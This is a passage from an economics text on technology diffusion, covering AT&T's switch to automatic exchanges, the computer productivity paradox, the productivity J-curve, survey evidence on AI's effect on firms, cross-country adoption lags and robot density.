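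The formula probably exaggerates the difference. People don't call more often just because the network includes more strangers. Between 1902 and 1937, the number of telephones in the country rose about tenfold but the number of calls only sixfold. Equipment for a city also costs more than equipment for a village. If savings rose only in proportion to the number of subscribers, small exchanges would still be automated last, but after a shorter delay.

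Independent companies, however, also opened early automatic exchanges in rural areas. In a village with no night operator, an automatic switch let residents call a doctor at 3 a.m., a benefit that a comparison of operating costs leaves out. Exchange size therefore explains the order in which AT&T converted its exchanges better than it explains where automatic switching was useful.

### Monopoly and regulation

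AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this period, which might seem a simpler explanation. It had little competition in most places, and regulators limited its return on capital, so it might have had little reason to cut costs.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation of this kind encourages a company to invest in equipment, because a larger stock of capital justifies higher charges. Newspapers often reported that charges rose when a town got dial service. AT&T also wanted to expand, and manual switchboards limited the size of its networks. But regulation also worked against automation, because the company needed approval to change its prices and faced public criticism and congressional hearings over the loss of operators' jobs.

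Other countries' experience suggests that American regulation was not the main cause. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia's dates were 1912 and 1991. State postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries, under different rules from AT&T's, yet both conversions took longer than AT&T's 59 years.

However, these organisations were also large and faced little competition, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of monopoly itself. Competition might have forced AT&T to move faster, or it might have divided each city between companies too small to justify an automatic exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross favour the second possibility and cite a study that found that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. But cement is a distant comparison, and independent telephone companies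 adopted Strowger's switch before AT&T did, which is some evidence for the first. Monopoly may therefore have contributed to the first thirty years of delay, but it less convincingly explains why AT&T automated Chicago-sized markets decades before small towns, since AT&T was a monopoly in both.

### The causes of delay compared

Surviving plant and the need to reorganise both delayed the spread of electric factories. The new plants that Devine describes from the 1890s, including a Connecticut wheel factory with workshops in six separate wings, used group drive rather than unit drive, although motors were available and the owners had no old shafts to protect. Surviving plant was therefore not the only obstacle. Until about 1910, much of the delay probably came from unsuitable machine tools and the time engineers needed to work out better layouts. Later, when better designs and cheap current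 were available, surviving plant was probably the larger obstacle, because an owner who wanted the full benefit had to replace a building as well as an engine.

At AT&T, reorganisation and imperfect switches explain most of the delay before 1919, and scale explains most of it afterwards. Surviving plant probably mattered less, because manual exchanges needed so many operators that they were expensive to run, and the scrapping rule favours early replacement of equipment with high running costs.

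Small towns had to wait for automatic exchanges, but small workshops could benefit from electric motors sooner than from steam. David and Wright report that in Japan, electric motors were about as profitable in small weaving factories as in large ones, while steam engines suited only large factories because of their fixed costs. Many small Japanese firms went straight from hand looms to electric power.

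Hybrid corn required much less reorganisation than either technology. A farmer could plant it in the same fields with mostly the same methods, and it spread within a few years once suitable seed was available. But a technology can spread slowly even when it requires little reorganisation. The earlier change from water power to steam left the shafts, belts and layout of factories largely as they were. According to research by Hornbeck and colleagues that Damron cites, steam still spread slowly because switching was costly and mill owners had already invested in water power.

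## The computer productivity paradox and unmeasured investment

David told the history of electric factories to answer a question about computers. American firms had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before. The economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987. Economists now call the puzzle the Solow paradox.

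Triplett (1998) reports in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* that output per hour of work in the United States grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, fast enough to double in 24 years. After 1973 it grew by 1.1% a year, a rate at which doubling would take 63 years. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% a year to 0.2%. Most other industrial countries slowed down in a similar way.

The paradox combines two questions: why productivity growth slowed in 1973, and why computers did not speed it up again. Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the slowdown was a problem but "not a computer problem". Computers could have been raising productivity while something else slowed its growth.

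### Too few computers, or too little counted output

One explanation is that firms had too few computers to make much difference. Economists test this with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output into the contributions of each input:

output growth = s_C g_C + s_K g_K + s_L g_L + g_A.

Here C stands for computers, K for other capital and L for labour. Each s is an input's share of total costs, and each g is its yearly growth. The exception is g_A, which is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth left over after counting the inputs. If computers account for 1% of costs and firms increase their stock of them by 25% a year, computers add only 0.25 percentage points to yearly output growth.

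The estimates that Triplett reviews are about that size. Computers made up 2% or less of the capital stock and added around 0.2 points a year to growth, or only 0.3 or 0.4 points if they were assumed to earn much higher returns than other equipment. These estimates are a good reason not to expect a boom from computers alone, but they don't show whether computers changed how well firms used their other inputs, because any such effect would be in g_A.

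Another explanation is that statisticians failed to count much of what computers produced. More than 70% of private investment in computers went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services, where output is hard to define. For example, a withdrawal from a cash machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals for the same amount of business, so the bank's costs hardly changed. Customers gained convenience, but banks usually did not charge for it, so it did not count as output.

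Triplett accepts that errors of this kind could hide some of the benefit of computers, but doubts that they explain the paradox. Productivity growth fell abruptly in 1973, whereas services had been growing gradually for decades. Better measures of banking output did not show faster growth. Kevin Stiroh's study of 35 industries also weakens this explanation. In industries that used computers heavily, total factor productivity growth fell as the stock of computers rose. These industries included manufacturers of stone, clay and glass products, whose output should be easier to measure than a bank's.

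Some economists pointed instead to the large number of new products, which seemed inconsistent with weak productivity growth. But productivity growth depends on the rate of improvement, so the number of new products has to keep rising to hold growth steady. The average American grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period, but their range only doubled, after quadrupling in the first.

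### Private gains and wasted spending

Computers can also be profitable for an individual firm without raising total output. Suppose two stockbrokers can each spend $1 million a year on computers to trade faster. If only one buys them, that broker takes $3 million of the other's profits, a net gain of $2 million. If both buy, neither is faster and each is $1 million worse off. This is the business-stealing effect from the games of adoption timing. Triplett cites a study of American share trading that concluded that better information mainly changed who received the gains.

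Firms may also have wasted money. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion. Even when upgrades succeeded, staff had to unlearn old commands and learn new ones, and few firms recorded the cost of that time.

A more hopeful explanation is that computers, like electric motors, need complementary investment, so the gains should arrive after firms have reorganised. Triplett doubts the comparison with electricity, because the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity became cheaper much more slowly. Firms therefore threw out their mechanical calculators quickly, whereas many factories kept their water wheels and steam engines. His objection is strong against the idea that old equipment delayed the gains from computers, but weaker against the idea that reorganisation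 did, since a cheap computer does not make it easier to change people's jobs.

### Returns over one year and over seven

National totals cannot show whether firms that bought more computers became more productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, studied about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. These firms produced about 15% of the country's output, though the sample left out most banks and insurers because they did not report the necessary figures.

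Brynjolfsson and Hitt calculated each firm's productivity growth after allowing for labour and ordinary capital, and estimated how it varied with the growth of the firm's stock of computers. They expressed the result as an elasticity, where 0.01 means that a firm with 10% more computers produces 0.1% more output. Computers accounted for about 1% of the value these firms added, so we would expect an elasticity of 0.01 if computers earned the same return as other investments. A higher elasticity suggests that the computers, or something firms did alongside them, raised productivity.

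They made the comparison over intervals of one to seven years:

| Interval | Basic estimate | Allowing for year and industry | Using instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 2 years | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| 3 years | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0.034 |
| 4 years | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| 5 years | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 6 years | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 7 years | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.036 |

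In the basic estimates, computers earned a normal return over one year and nearly three times as much over seven. If a firm's stock of computers grows by 25% a year, an elasticity of 0.028 adds 0.7 points to the firm's yearly growth, 0.45 points more than a normal return would add. In the published version, which covers 527 firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) report that computers' contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years than over one.

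Their explanation is that firms buy computers quickly but take years to change work practices, training and lines of authority. They describe a wholesaler that bought a computerised inventory system and then reorganised how it handled stock. Its total factor productivity rose by more than 9% a quarter. The firm needed much less stock of each product but used the freed space to carry more products, so its total inventory hardly fell and did not reflect the gain. *Beyond Computation*, a review by the same two economists, similarly concludes from case studies and company data that organisational investment strongly affects the value of computers.

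However, the estimates in the table include no measure of how firms organised their work. Reorganisation is an inference from the delay, and the delay is less certain than it looks. The three-year estimate is close to zero. The seven-year estimate comes from 488 observations and has a standard error of 0.015, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 0.06. But an alternative method that does not treat labour as an independent input gives estimates that rise at every interval.

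Errors in the data could also produce a rising pattern. If surveyors miscount a firm's computers at random, the mistakes make up a larger share of the measured change over one year than over seven. Estimates over short intervals would then understate the effect of computers more than estimates over long ones, even if the true effect were immediate.

#### Reverse causation

The firms may also have bought computers because they were doing well. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used instruments, which are variables that should affect how many computers a firm buys but have no other connection with its productivity. One was the share of a firm's personal computers already connected to a network, since a firm with a high share could easily add more machines.

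The estimates that use instruments are mostly at least as high as the basic ones, which is some evidence that computers raise productivity. But a well-managed firm might connect its computers early and also become more productive for other reasons, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt concede that their instruments are less than ideal. The instruments are also meant to correct for random errors in the data, and the estimates that use them show no steady rise. The evidence for high returns is therefore stronger than the evidence that returns arrive late.

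Brynjolfsson and Hitt also argue against reverse causation by comparing computers with research spending. If successful firms spent more on everything, the estimated return to research should have risen over longer intervals, as the return to computers did, but it did not. This makes reverse causation less likely, though good managers might still favour computers in particular.

They also considered whether software and other uncounted technical inputs could explain the high returns. After correcting for misclassified computers and staff, they calculated that firms would still have needed about $6.50 of such inputs for every dollar of measured computers to explain the returns. They found that implausible, which made organisational investment the most likely explanation for the rest.

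None of this shows how much the whole economy gained. A firm's returns include profits taken from rivals and exclude benefits that competition passes on to customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitt note that total corporate profits had not fallen, as they might have if firms were mainly competing for the same customers. But many other things affect profits, so this is only weak evidence.

### The revival after 1995 and Gordon's objection

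American productivity growth eventually recovered. The Chicago Fed (2003) cites an official estimate that, after allowing for the business cycle, output per hour grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster in 1995–2002 than in 1973–95. Someone who thought the gains from computers were delayed would have predicted roughly this.

Robert Gordon objected that the timing proved little about the users of computers. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, he accepted that productivity had grown tremendously in the industries that made computers, but saw only limited evidence of extra growth in the industries that used them. For example, if computer makers produce 4% of a country's output and their productivity rises by 25% a year, they add one percentage point to national productivity growth, even if productivity in every other industry stays the same.

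Gordon's objection and the company data can both be right. The firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's sample could have gained from computers while their industries gained much less, either because the firms took some of those gains from competitors or because customers received benefits that nobody counted. The data end in 1994, so they cannot show what caused the later revival.

### The productivity J-curve

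If reorganisation is an investment, leaving it out of the accounts distorts measured productivity in a predictable way. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies this idea to general purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Firms that adopt one have to build intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and customers who know how to order online, and national accounts leave out much of this capital.

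While a firm builds intangible capital, it uses workers and equipment that could have been making goods for sale. Statisticians count these inputs but not the intangible capital they produce, so they understate productivity. Later, the firm uses that capital to make more goods. Statisticians count the goods but leave out the capital used to make them, so they overstate productivity. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping first and then rising.

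Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom can make $100,000 worth of goods a year. It moves 10 workers to redesigning its operations in year 1, 20 in year 2 and 10 in year 3. Each dollar of redesign work adds 30 cents a year to output for the next five years, a return of about 15%. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, except for the two productivity columns, where 100 is the level before the redesign.

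| Year | Uncounted investment | Extra output from earlier investment | Counted output | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 8.3 | 83 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 112 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 112 | 100 |

True productivity counts the redesign work as output and its later services as an input. In year 2, for example, output is 8.3 + 2.0 = $10.3 million, and input is $10 million of labour plus $0.3 million of services from the previous year's work. By this measure the firm never became more productive. It made an ordinary investment that the accounts left out. In year 3 the omitted output and omitted input almost cancel. In year 5 the level of measured productivity is still 12% too high, but its growth rate of zero is correct.

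For a whole economy with one type of new capital, the error in the growth rate is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1)(zI/Y)(g_I − g_K).

Here z is the price of a unit of counted investment, such as a computer, and λ is what the unit is worth to the firm once installed, including the intangible capital that goes with it. The first term is therefore the hidden investment per dollar of counted investment. The second is counted investment as a share of output. The third is the growth rate of investment minus that of the capital stock.

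Suppose that firms make $3 of hidden investment for every dollar they spend on computers, and that computer spending is 1% of output. If this spending grows by 40% a year and the stock of computers by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 0.6 percentage points. If spending growth then slows to 10% while the stock still grows by 20%, the figures overstate it by 0.3 points. Once both grow at the same rate, the error in measured productivity growth disappears, even if firms continue to make hidden investments.

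#### How large the hidden investment is

Nobody records λ, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If companies with an extra dollar of research capital are worth $2.90 more on the stock market, they treat the extra $1.90 as a sign of hidden investment and the costs of adjustment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that adjusting for intangible capital related to computers and software would raise the measured level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

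Share prices are an uncertain guide to unmeasured investment, because a high price may reflect a monopoly or investors' optimism. Well-run companies may also be worth more and buy more software, even if the software does not raise their value.

Even if the 15.9% figure is right, it does not necessarily explain why growth slowed. In a working-paper version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the correction adds about 0.3 points a year to growth between then and 2017. It could explain a slowdown after 2004 only if it were smaller for the years before. If most of the 11.3% built up over the preceding twenty years, the correction for those years would be about 0.5 points a year, and applying it would make the slowdown look worse.

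While measured productivity is still falling, a J-curve is also hard to distinguish from a failed investment. If the redesign in the example had been worthless, measured productivity would have been 90 in year 1, the same as in the successful case, and 80 rather than 83 in year 2. The difference would have been obvious only from year 3. Low productivity after a large investment is therefore not evidence that gains will follow.

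### AI and company productivity

In an earlier chapter on AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that high hopes for a technology's future are compatible with poor productivity figures, which describe the past. In their 2018 paper, they asked whether hidden investment in AI could already explain slow growth. American output grew by 2.17% a year in 2010–17, compared with 2.72% in 2000–07. Applied to 2017, the difference was worth $107 billion. Companies had spent an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion on AI in 2016, so to account for this gap, each dollar would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this ratio plausible but did not measure it. They also thought that AI spending had been too small in earlier years to explain much of the slowdown, and in their revised paper they call the effects "small but growing".

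*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain over those three years was 0.29%. In Britain, information and communications firms reported the largest gain of any industry, at 0.8%.

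The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year. American executives expected 2.3%. But 60% of all executives expected no effect.

These averages are approximate because executives chose from five broad answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted every productivity gain above 5% as 7.5%, even a gain of 30%. About 12% of executives expected a gain above 5%. If those gains averaged 15%, the average expected gain across all firms would be about 2.3% instead of 1.4%.

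The results suggest that the effect has been small so far. Light use alone may explain this. Executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and American employees in a parallel survey reported about 1.8. A person who gets 25% more done in 1.8 hours of a 40-hour week produces only about 1% more in total. This also helps reconcile the survey with the experiments it cites, which found large gains in particular tasks such as writing and customer support.

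The survey gives less support to the J-curve. If many firms were in the early, falling part of the curve, we might expect many to report that AI had reduced their sales per employee, but most of the firms that reported any effect reported a gain. However, executives may have left out the cost of retraining and redesign when they judged the effect of AI, and the main questions did not cover that spending. Sales per employee also excludes benefits that customers receive for free, so the survey cannot rule out a measurement gap.

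The forecasts also do not establish that larger gains are merely delayed. The executives have predicted their own sales and employment well a year ahead, so their views are worth taking seriously, but predicting the effect of a changing technology over three years is a different task. Economists' forecasts differ even more. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could raise output per worker by 1.5 points every year for a decade.

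## Measured speeds in industry: across countries, between firms and inside firms

Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI, but only lightly. Older industrial techniques show a similar gap between first use and heavy use. A technique has to reach a country, spread between its firms, and then take over more of the work inside each firm. These steps can happen at very different speeds, and most published figures cover only one of them.

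### Dating a technique's arrival

Economists often don't know when a country first used a technology, but they do have yearly quantities, such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses such quantities to estimate when 15 technologies arrived in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

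Their model treats a technology as a growing family of production methods. The tractor, for example, includes every later version of the tractor. When a country has only a few of these methods, each new one raises productivity a lot, but later ones add less. Use of the technology therefore grows fastest just after it arrives. In the 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn express this as

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)],

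where m is the logarithm of the amount of use in year t, T is the year of arrival, y is the logarithm of national output, and y − l is the logarithm of output per person. Only β₁ and T differ between countries.

After allowing for income and the trend that all countries share, use grows at a yearly rate of c/(t − T), where c is 0.3β₃. If c is 1, a country where use is growing 10 percentage points faster than the trend must have adopted the technology ten years ago, and one where it is growing 2.5 points faster must have adopted it 40 years ago. The estimate of the adoption date depends on how quickly growth slows, so it works even if the records begin after the technology arrived.

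For steam and motor ships, this method gives an arrival date of 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The curve is steeper for Argentina and steeper still for Japan, so their estimated dates are later, 1868 and 1901. Nigeria's is 1959, a lag of 171 years from the patent.

These dates rely on strong assumptions. Comin and Hobijn estimated β₂ and β₃ from American data and applied them to every other country. A boom in shipping for an unrelated reason could therefore look like a recent arrival. Of the 1,278 technology-country pairs in the 2008 version, 394 had an estimated arrival more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn left these out, along with 51 imprecise estimates. This probably makes the average lag too long, because they dropped dates that were much too early but had no similar test for dates that were much too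 late.

### Arriving late and being used little

A country can have few telephones because they arrived late or because people bought few of them afterwards. In the equation, a later arrival shifts the curve to the right, while lower use shifts it down without changing its shape. If two countries with the same income adopt the telephone in the same year, but one always has half as many as the other, its curve is lower by ln 2, or 0.69, in every year.

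Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, note that Vietnam reached America's 1980 level of personal computers per head in 1994. That 14-year gap could reflect a late start, slow growth afterwards, or both, and a comparison of levels cannot separate the two causes.

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over the past two centuries poor countries have caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but have fallen further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They estimate that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones, even after allowing for income. For cars, the figure is about a quarter.

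A similar difference existed in nineteenth-century cotton spinning. Comin and Hobijn cite the economist Gregory Clark's argument that differences in how intensively mills used their spindles were key to explaining why productivity was much lower in India than in Massachusetts. A list of countries that had spindles would not show these differences.

### Whether lags have shortened

Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 41 years from invention to arrival. Their averages for individual technologies vary widely:

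| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

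On average, a technology invented one year later has a 1.1% shorter lag, so the lag halves about every 62 years. It has fallen faster in developing economies than in advanced ones. According to the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, adoption began speeding up long before digital technology and continued to do so throughout the two centuries they studied. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

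However, the shortest lags partly reflect how researchers measure them. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them could have a lag of more than 14 years. If countries adopted a technology at an even rate over 50 years, those that adopted it within the first 14 would have an average lag of only seven.

The starting dates also mark different stages of development. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973. The solar and electric car lags therefore include years of development before there was much to buy, which the 4G lag leaves out. The mobile figures also count people within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

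Personal computers are better evidence that lags have shortened. Almost all of the 63 countries with usable estimates adopted them within 17 years of 1973, and the data continue well beyond that, so short records cannot explain the result. But some recent technologies have been slow to arrive, and the date of arrival does not determine how fast a technology then spreads within a country.

### Between firms

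Robots spread more slowly between American firms than many other major innovations did. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, surveyed 100 large American firms and 75 Japanese ones. In ten American industries, it took an average of about 12 years after an industry's first robot for half of its major potential users to start using them. For numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions rather than being operated by hand, it took only about five years.

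In four Japanese industries, half the major potential users had robots after about eight years. Mansfield found that Japan's later start could explain the whole difference in speed from the United States, because Japanese firms could draw on earlier experience there and elsewhere. This fits his view of diffusion as learning from earlier users, though a comparison of ten industries with four can't rule out other explanations.

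These figures appear to conflict with others that show slower adoption of similar machines. In the British survey that Karshenas and Stoneman used to test theories of rivalry, only 25% of engineering establishments had adopted computer-controlled machine tools 12 years after the first establishment did. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, cites US Census Bureau data showing that 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots in 2021, 60 years after a factory installed the first one, the Unimate.

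Much of the difference comes from who is in the population. Mansfield counted major potential users, which were large firms in industries that had already started using robots. The Census counts every manufacturing establishment, including small workshops with little use for a robot. It also counts sites rather than companies. A company with twenty factories and a robot in one of them is a full adopter in Mansfield's count, but only one of its twenty sites is an adopter in the Census figure.

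The table below puts these speeds beside those from earlier sections.

| Technique | What is counted | Years from first use to half | Takeover time in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Acres of corn | Not available | 4 |
| Numerically controlled tools, US | Major potential users in an industry | 5 | 7.5 |
| Robots, Japan | Major potential users in four industries | 8 | 12 |
| Robots, US | Major potential users in ten industries | 12 | 18 |
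| Oxygen furnaces, Japan | Tons of steel | Under 8 | 15 |
| Oxygen furnaces, US | Tons of steel | 16 | 15 |
| Electric motors, US | Power capacity of factory machinery | 35 | 28 |
| Automatic switching, AT&T | Share of its telephone system | 17 | 38 |
| Computers at work, US | Employed adults | Not available | 51 |
| Computer-controlled tools, Britain | Engineering establishments | 25% after 12 years | Not available |
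| Robots, US | All manufacturing establishments | 12% after 60 years | Not available |

Some of these takeover times are rough calculations. Those based on Mansfield's survey assume an industry of twenty firms that starts with one user. Those for American steel, AT&T and computers assume a logistic curve that passes through the shares at two dates and levels off at 100%. Goldschlag reports that the share of employed adults who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. This gives a takeover time of 51 years with a ceiling of 100%, or 38 years if only 70% of jobs would ever need a computer.

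The ceiling matters even more for interpreting the 12% of establishments that have robots. After sixty years, diffusion is only 12% complete if every establishment will eventually use robots, but 80% complete if robots will only ever suit 15% of establishments. In transportation equipment, 31% of establishments have them, so the ceiling in that industry is well above 15%, but we can't infer the ceiling for manufacturing as a whole from this.

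### Depth of use inside firms

In Mansfield's survey, Japan and the United States differed much more in how heavily firms used robots than in how many firms had started using them. In 1985 the Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per 10,000 employees as the American firms, depending on the industry.

Mansfield attributed a considerable part of the gap to the return firms required before investing. Japanese firms often bought robots that earned 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. He estimated that the Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American standard. By that estimate, the difference in required returns accounts for a factor of at least two, and other causes account for a factor of at most two to four.

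A threshold model like the one used earlier for farms can explain this if we apply it to the jobs within a single firm. Imagine a factory with ten jobs that a robot could do. The yearly returns from using a robot for each job are 45, 35, 28, 25, 22, 18, 14, 10, 7 and 4% of the robot's price. A firm that requires a return of at least 30% will buy two robots, and a firm that requires at least 20% will buy five. Both firms have adopted robots, and neither is ignorant or afraid of them. If robots became a third cheaper, each return would rise by half, and the firm that requires 30% would also buy five.

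It is less clear whether the American firms were right to stop at two. Mansfield mentions the view that they overestimated their cost of capital, in which case they turned down profitable robots. But he also notes that some economists thought capital did cost more in the United States, which would make a lower density of robots sensible.

Use can stall after first adoption for reasons other than unsuitable jobs. A firm may keep its older machines until they wear out, wait for staff to learn on the first new machine, or put off changing the factory layout, which wider use would require.

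#### Separating depth from first use

The share of an industry's work done with a technique equals the share of the industry's work done by firms that have adopted it, multiplied by the average share of their work for which they use it. If 60% of firms use a technique for 20% of their work, and all firms are the same size, it accounts for 12% of the industry's work. If the adopters are larger and do 80% of the industry's work, it accounts for 16%.

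The source of growth can change over time. In this example, the firms are the same size:

| Year | Firms using the technique | Average share of their work | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| 20 | 80% | 60% | 48% |

In the first ten years, the number of users triples and depth doubles, so new users contribute more than depth to the sixfold rise in total use. In the next ten, the number of users rises by only a third while depth triples. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add up to the total, depth accounts for 39% of the growth in the first decade and 79% in the second. A survey that counts only users would show diffusion slowing in the second decade, even though the technique takes over more additional work in that decade than in the first.

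Average depth can also be misleading on its own. Suppose the 60 adopters out of 100 firms raise their use from 20% to 21% of their work, while another 20 firms adopt and start at 5%. The average among adopters falls from 20% to 17%, even though no firm has cut back.

Slow growth inside firms can add a long delay even when first adoption is quick. If firms adopt a technique at a steady rate over 20 years, and each then converts its work at a steady rate over the next 20, half the firms have adopted it by year 10, but it does only an eighth of the work. It does half the work in year 20, when the last firm adopts it, and all of it only in year 40. The share of work follows an S-curve, even though adoption and conversion each proceed at a steady rate. This example assumes that every firm eventually converts all its work, which is unlikely for robots.

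### Counting robots today

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, but it represents the robot industry, so its forecast may be optimistic.

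The stock grew by only about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 robots must have gone out of use. Almost a third of the new robots therefore only replaced those, so sales figures alone would overstate how fast robots are spreading.

A count of robots also favours large countries. The federation therefore publishes robot density, the number of robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Its release *Roboterdichte* (2026) gives a world average of 152 for 2025. South Korea had 1,066, Germany 469, Japan 452, the United States 323 and China 193. China has by far the most robots, but it has a huge manufacturing workforce.

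Density differs from both the share of workers who use robots and the share of factories that have them. The table starts from an invented industry with 100 plants and 10,000 workers. Twelve of the plants have robots, and these employ 5,000 people and own 323 robots in total. Each of the other rows changes one thing about this industry.

| Case | Plants with robots | Employment at those plants | Robots per 10,000 workers |
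|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12% | 50% | 323 |
| One large user buys 250 more robots | 12% | 50% | 573 |
| Twelve more plants, with 20 workers each, buy one robot each | 24% | 52% | 335 |
| Plants without robots lay off 2,000 workers | 12% | 63% | 404 |

In the second row, density rises by 77% with no new adopters. In the third, the number of adopters doubles but density hardly changes. In the last row, density rises by a quarter although nobody buys a robot.

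Changes in the employment figures can therefore affect robot density as much as changes in the number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives South Korea a density of 1,220 for 2024, while a later release gives 1,066 for 2025. The federation does not explain the drop. Korean factories installed about 30,000 robots in 2025, so a revision of the data seems more likely than a sudden fall in robot use.

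The American figures of 12% of establishments in 2021 and 323 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025 are therefore compatible. Robots are probably concentrated in a minority of mostly larger plants, such as car factories. Neither figure measures how much of the work robots do. One robot may weld car bodies around the clock while another stands idle most of the day for lack of parts, but each counts as one robot.

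## What an adoption curve can reveal about its cause

Epidemic, probit and evolutionary models can all produce an S-curve. Even with a perfect count of robots, an S-curve would therefore show how fast they spread but not why some firms bought them years before others. The exact shape of the curve is more informative, because some explanations rule out shapes that others allow.

### Four reasons for late adoption

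Suppose that some farmers in a district plant a new seed years after their neighbours. At least four processes could explain this:

- Delay: farmers have decided to switch but put it off, or wait until they run out of the old seed.
- Contagion: farmers adopt when they hear about the seed, from users or from outside sources.
- Social influence: farmers adopt when enough others have, whatever the results.
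- Social learning: farmers adopt when other people's results convince them that the seed is worth its cost.

Under social influence, ten users with poor harvests are as persuasive as ten with good ones. Under social learning they are not.

People can also treat others' choices as evidence without seeing the results, which can lead to an information cascade. Suppose a new seed is equally likely to be good or bad, and each farmer has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The farmers decide in turn, seeing the earlier decisions but not the harvests, and each follows his own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two adopt, the third can infer that both had favourable hints, which together outweigh his own, so he adopts even if his hint is unfavourable. The fourth farmer learns nothing from the third's decision, so he is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone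 after him.

In this example, farmers end up adopting a bad seed about 16% of the time, and rejecting a good one just as often. A hundred farmers who pooled their hints would almost never make either mistake. If farmers could see each other's harvests, a few bad ones would soon end a mistaken cascade.

### What each process does to the curve

Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, showed that these processes leave different marks on the adoption curve, even when people vary widely.

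Delay alone cannot produce an S-curve. If every non-adopter has the same chance of switching each year, adoption is fastest at the start, as in the Bass model with q = 0. If the chances differ, prompt people tend to switch first and the remaining non-adopters are increasingly procrastinators, so adoption slows even more.

Contagion can produce an S-curve, but only within limits. Write s′ for the rate of change of the share s. The quantity to watch is

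s′ / (s(1 − s)),

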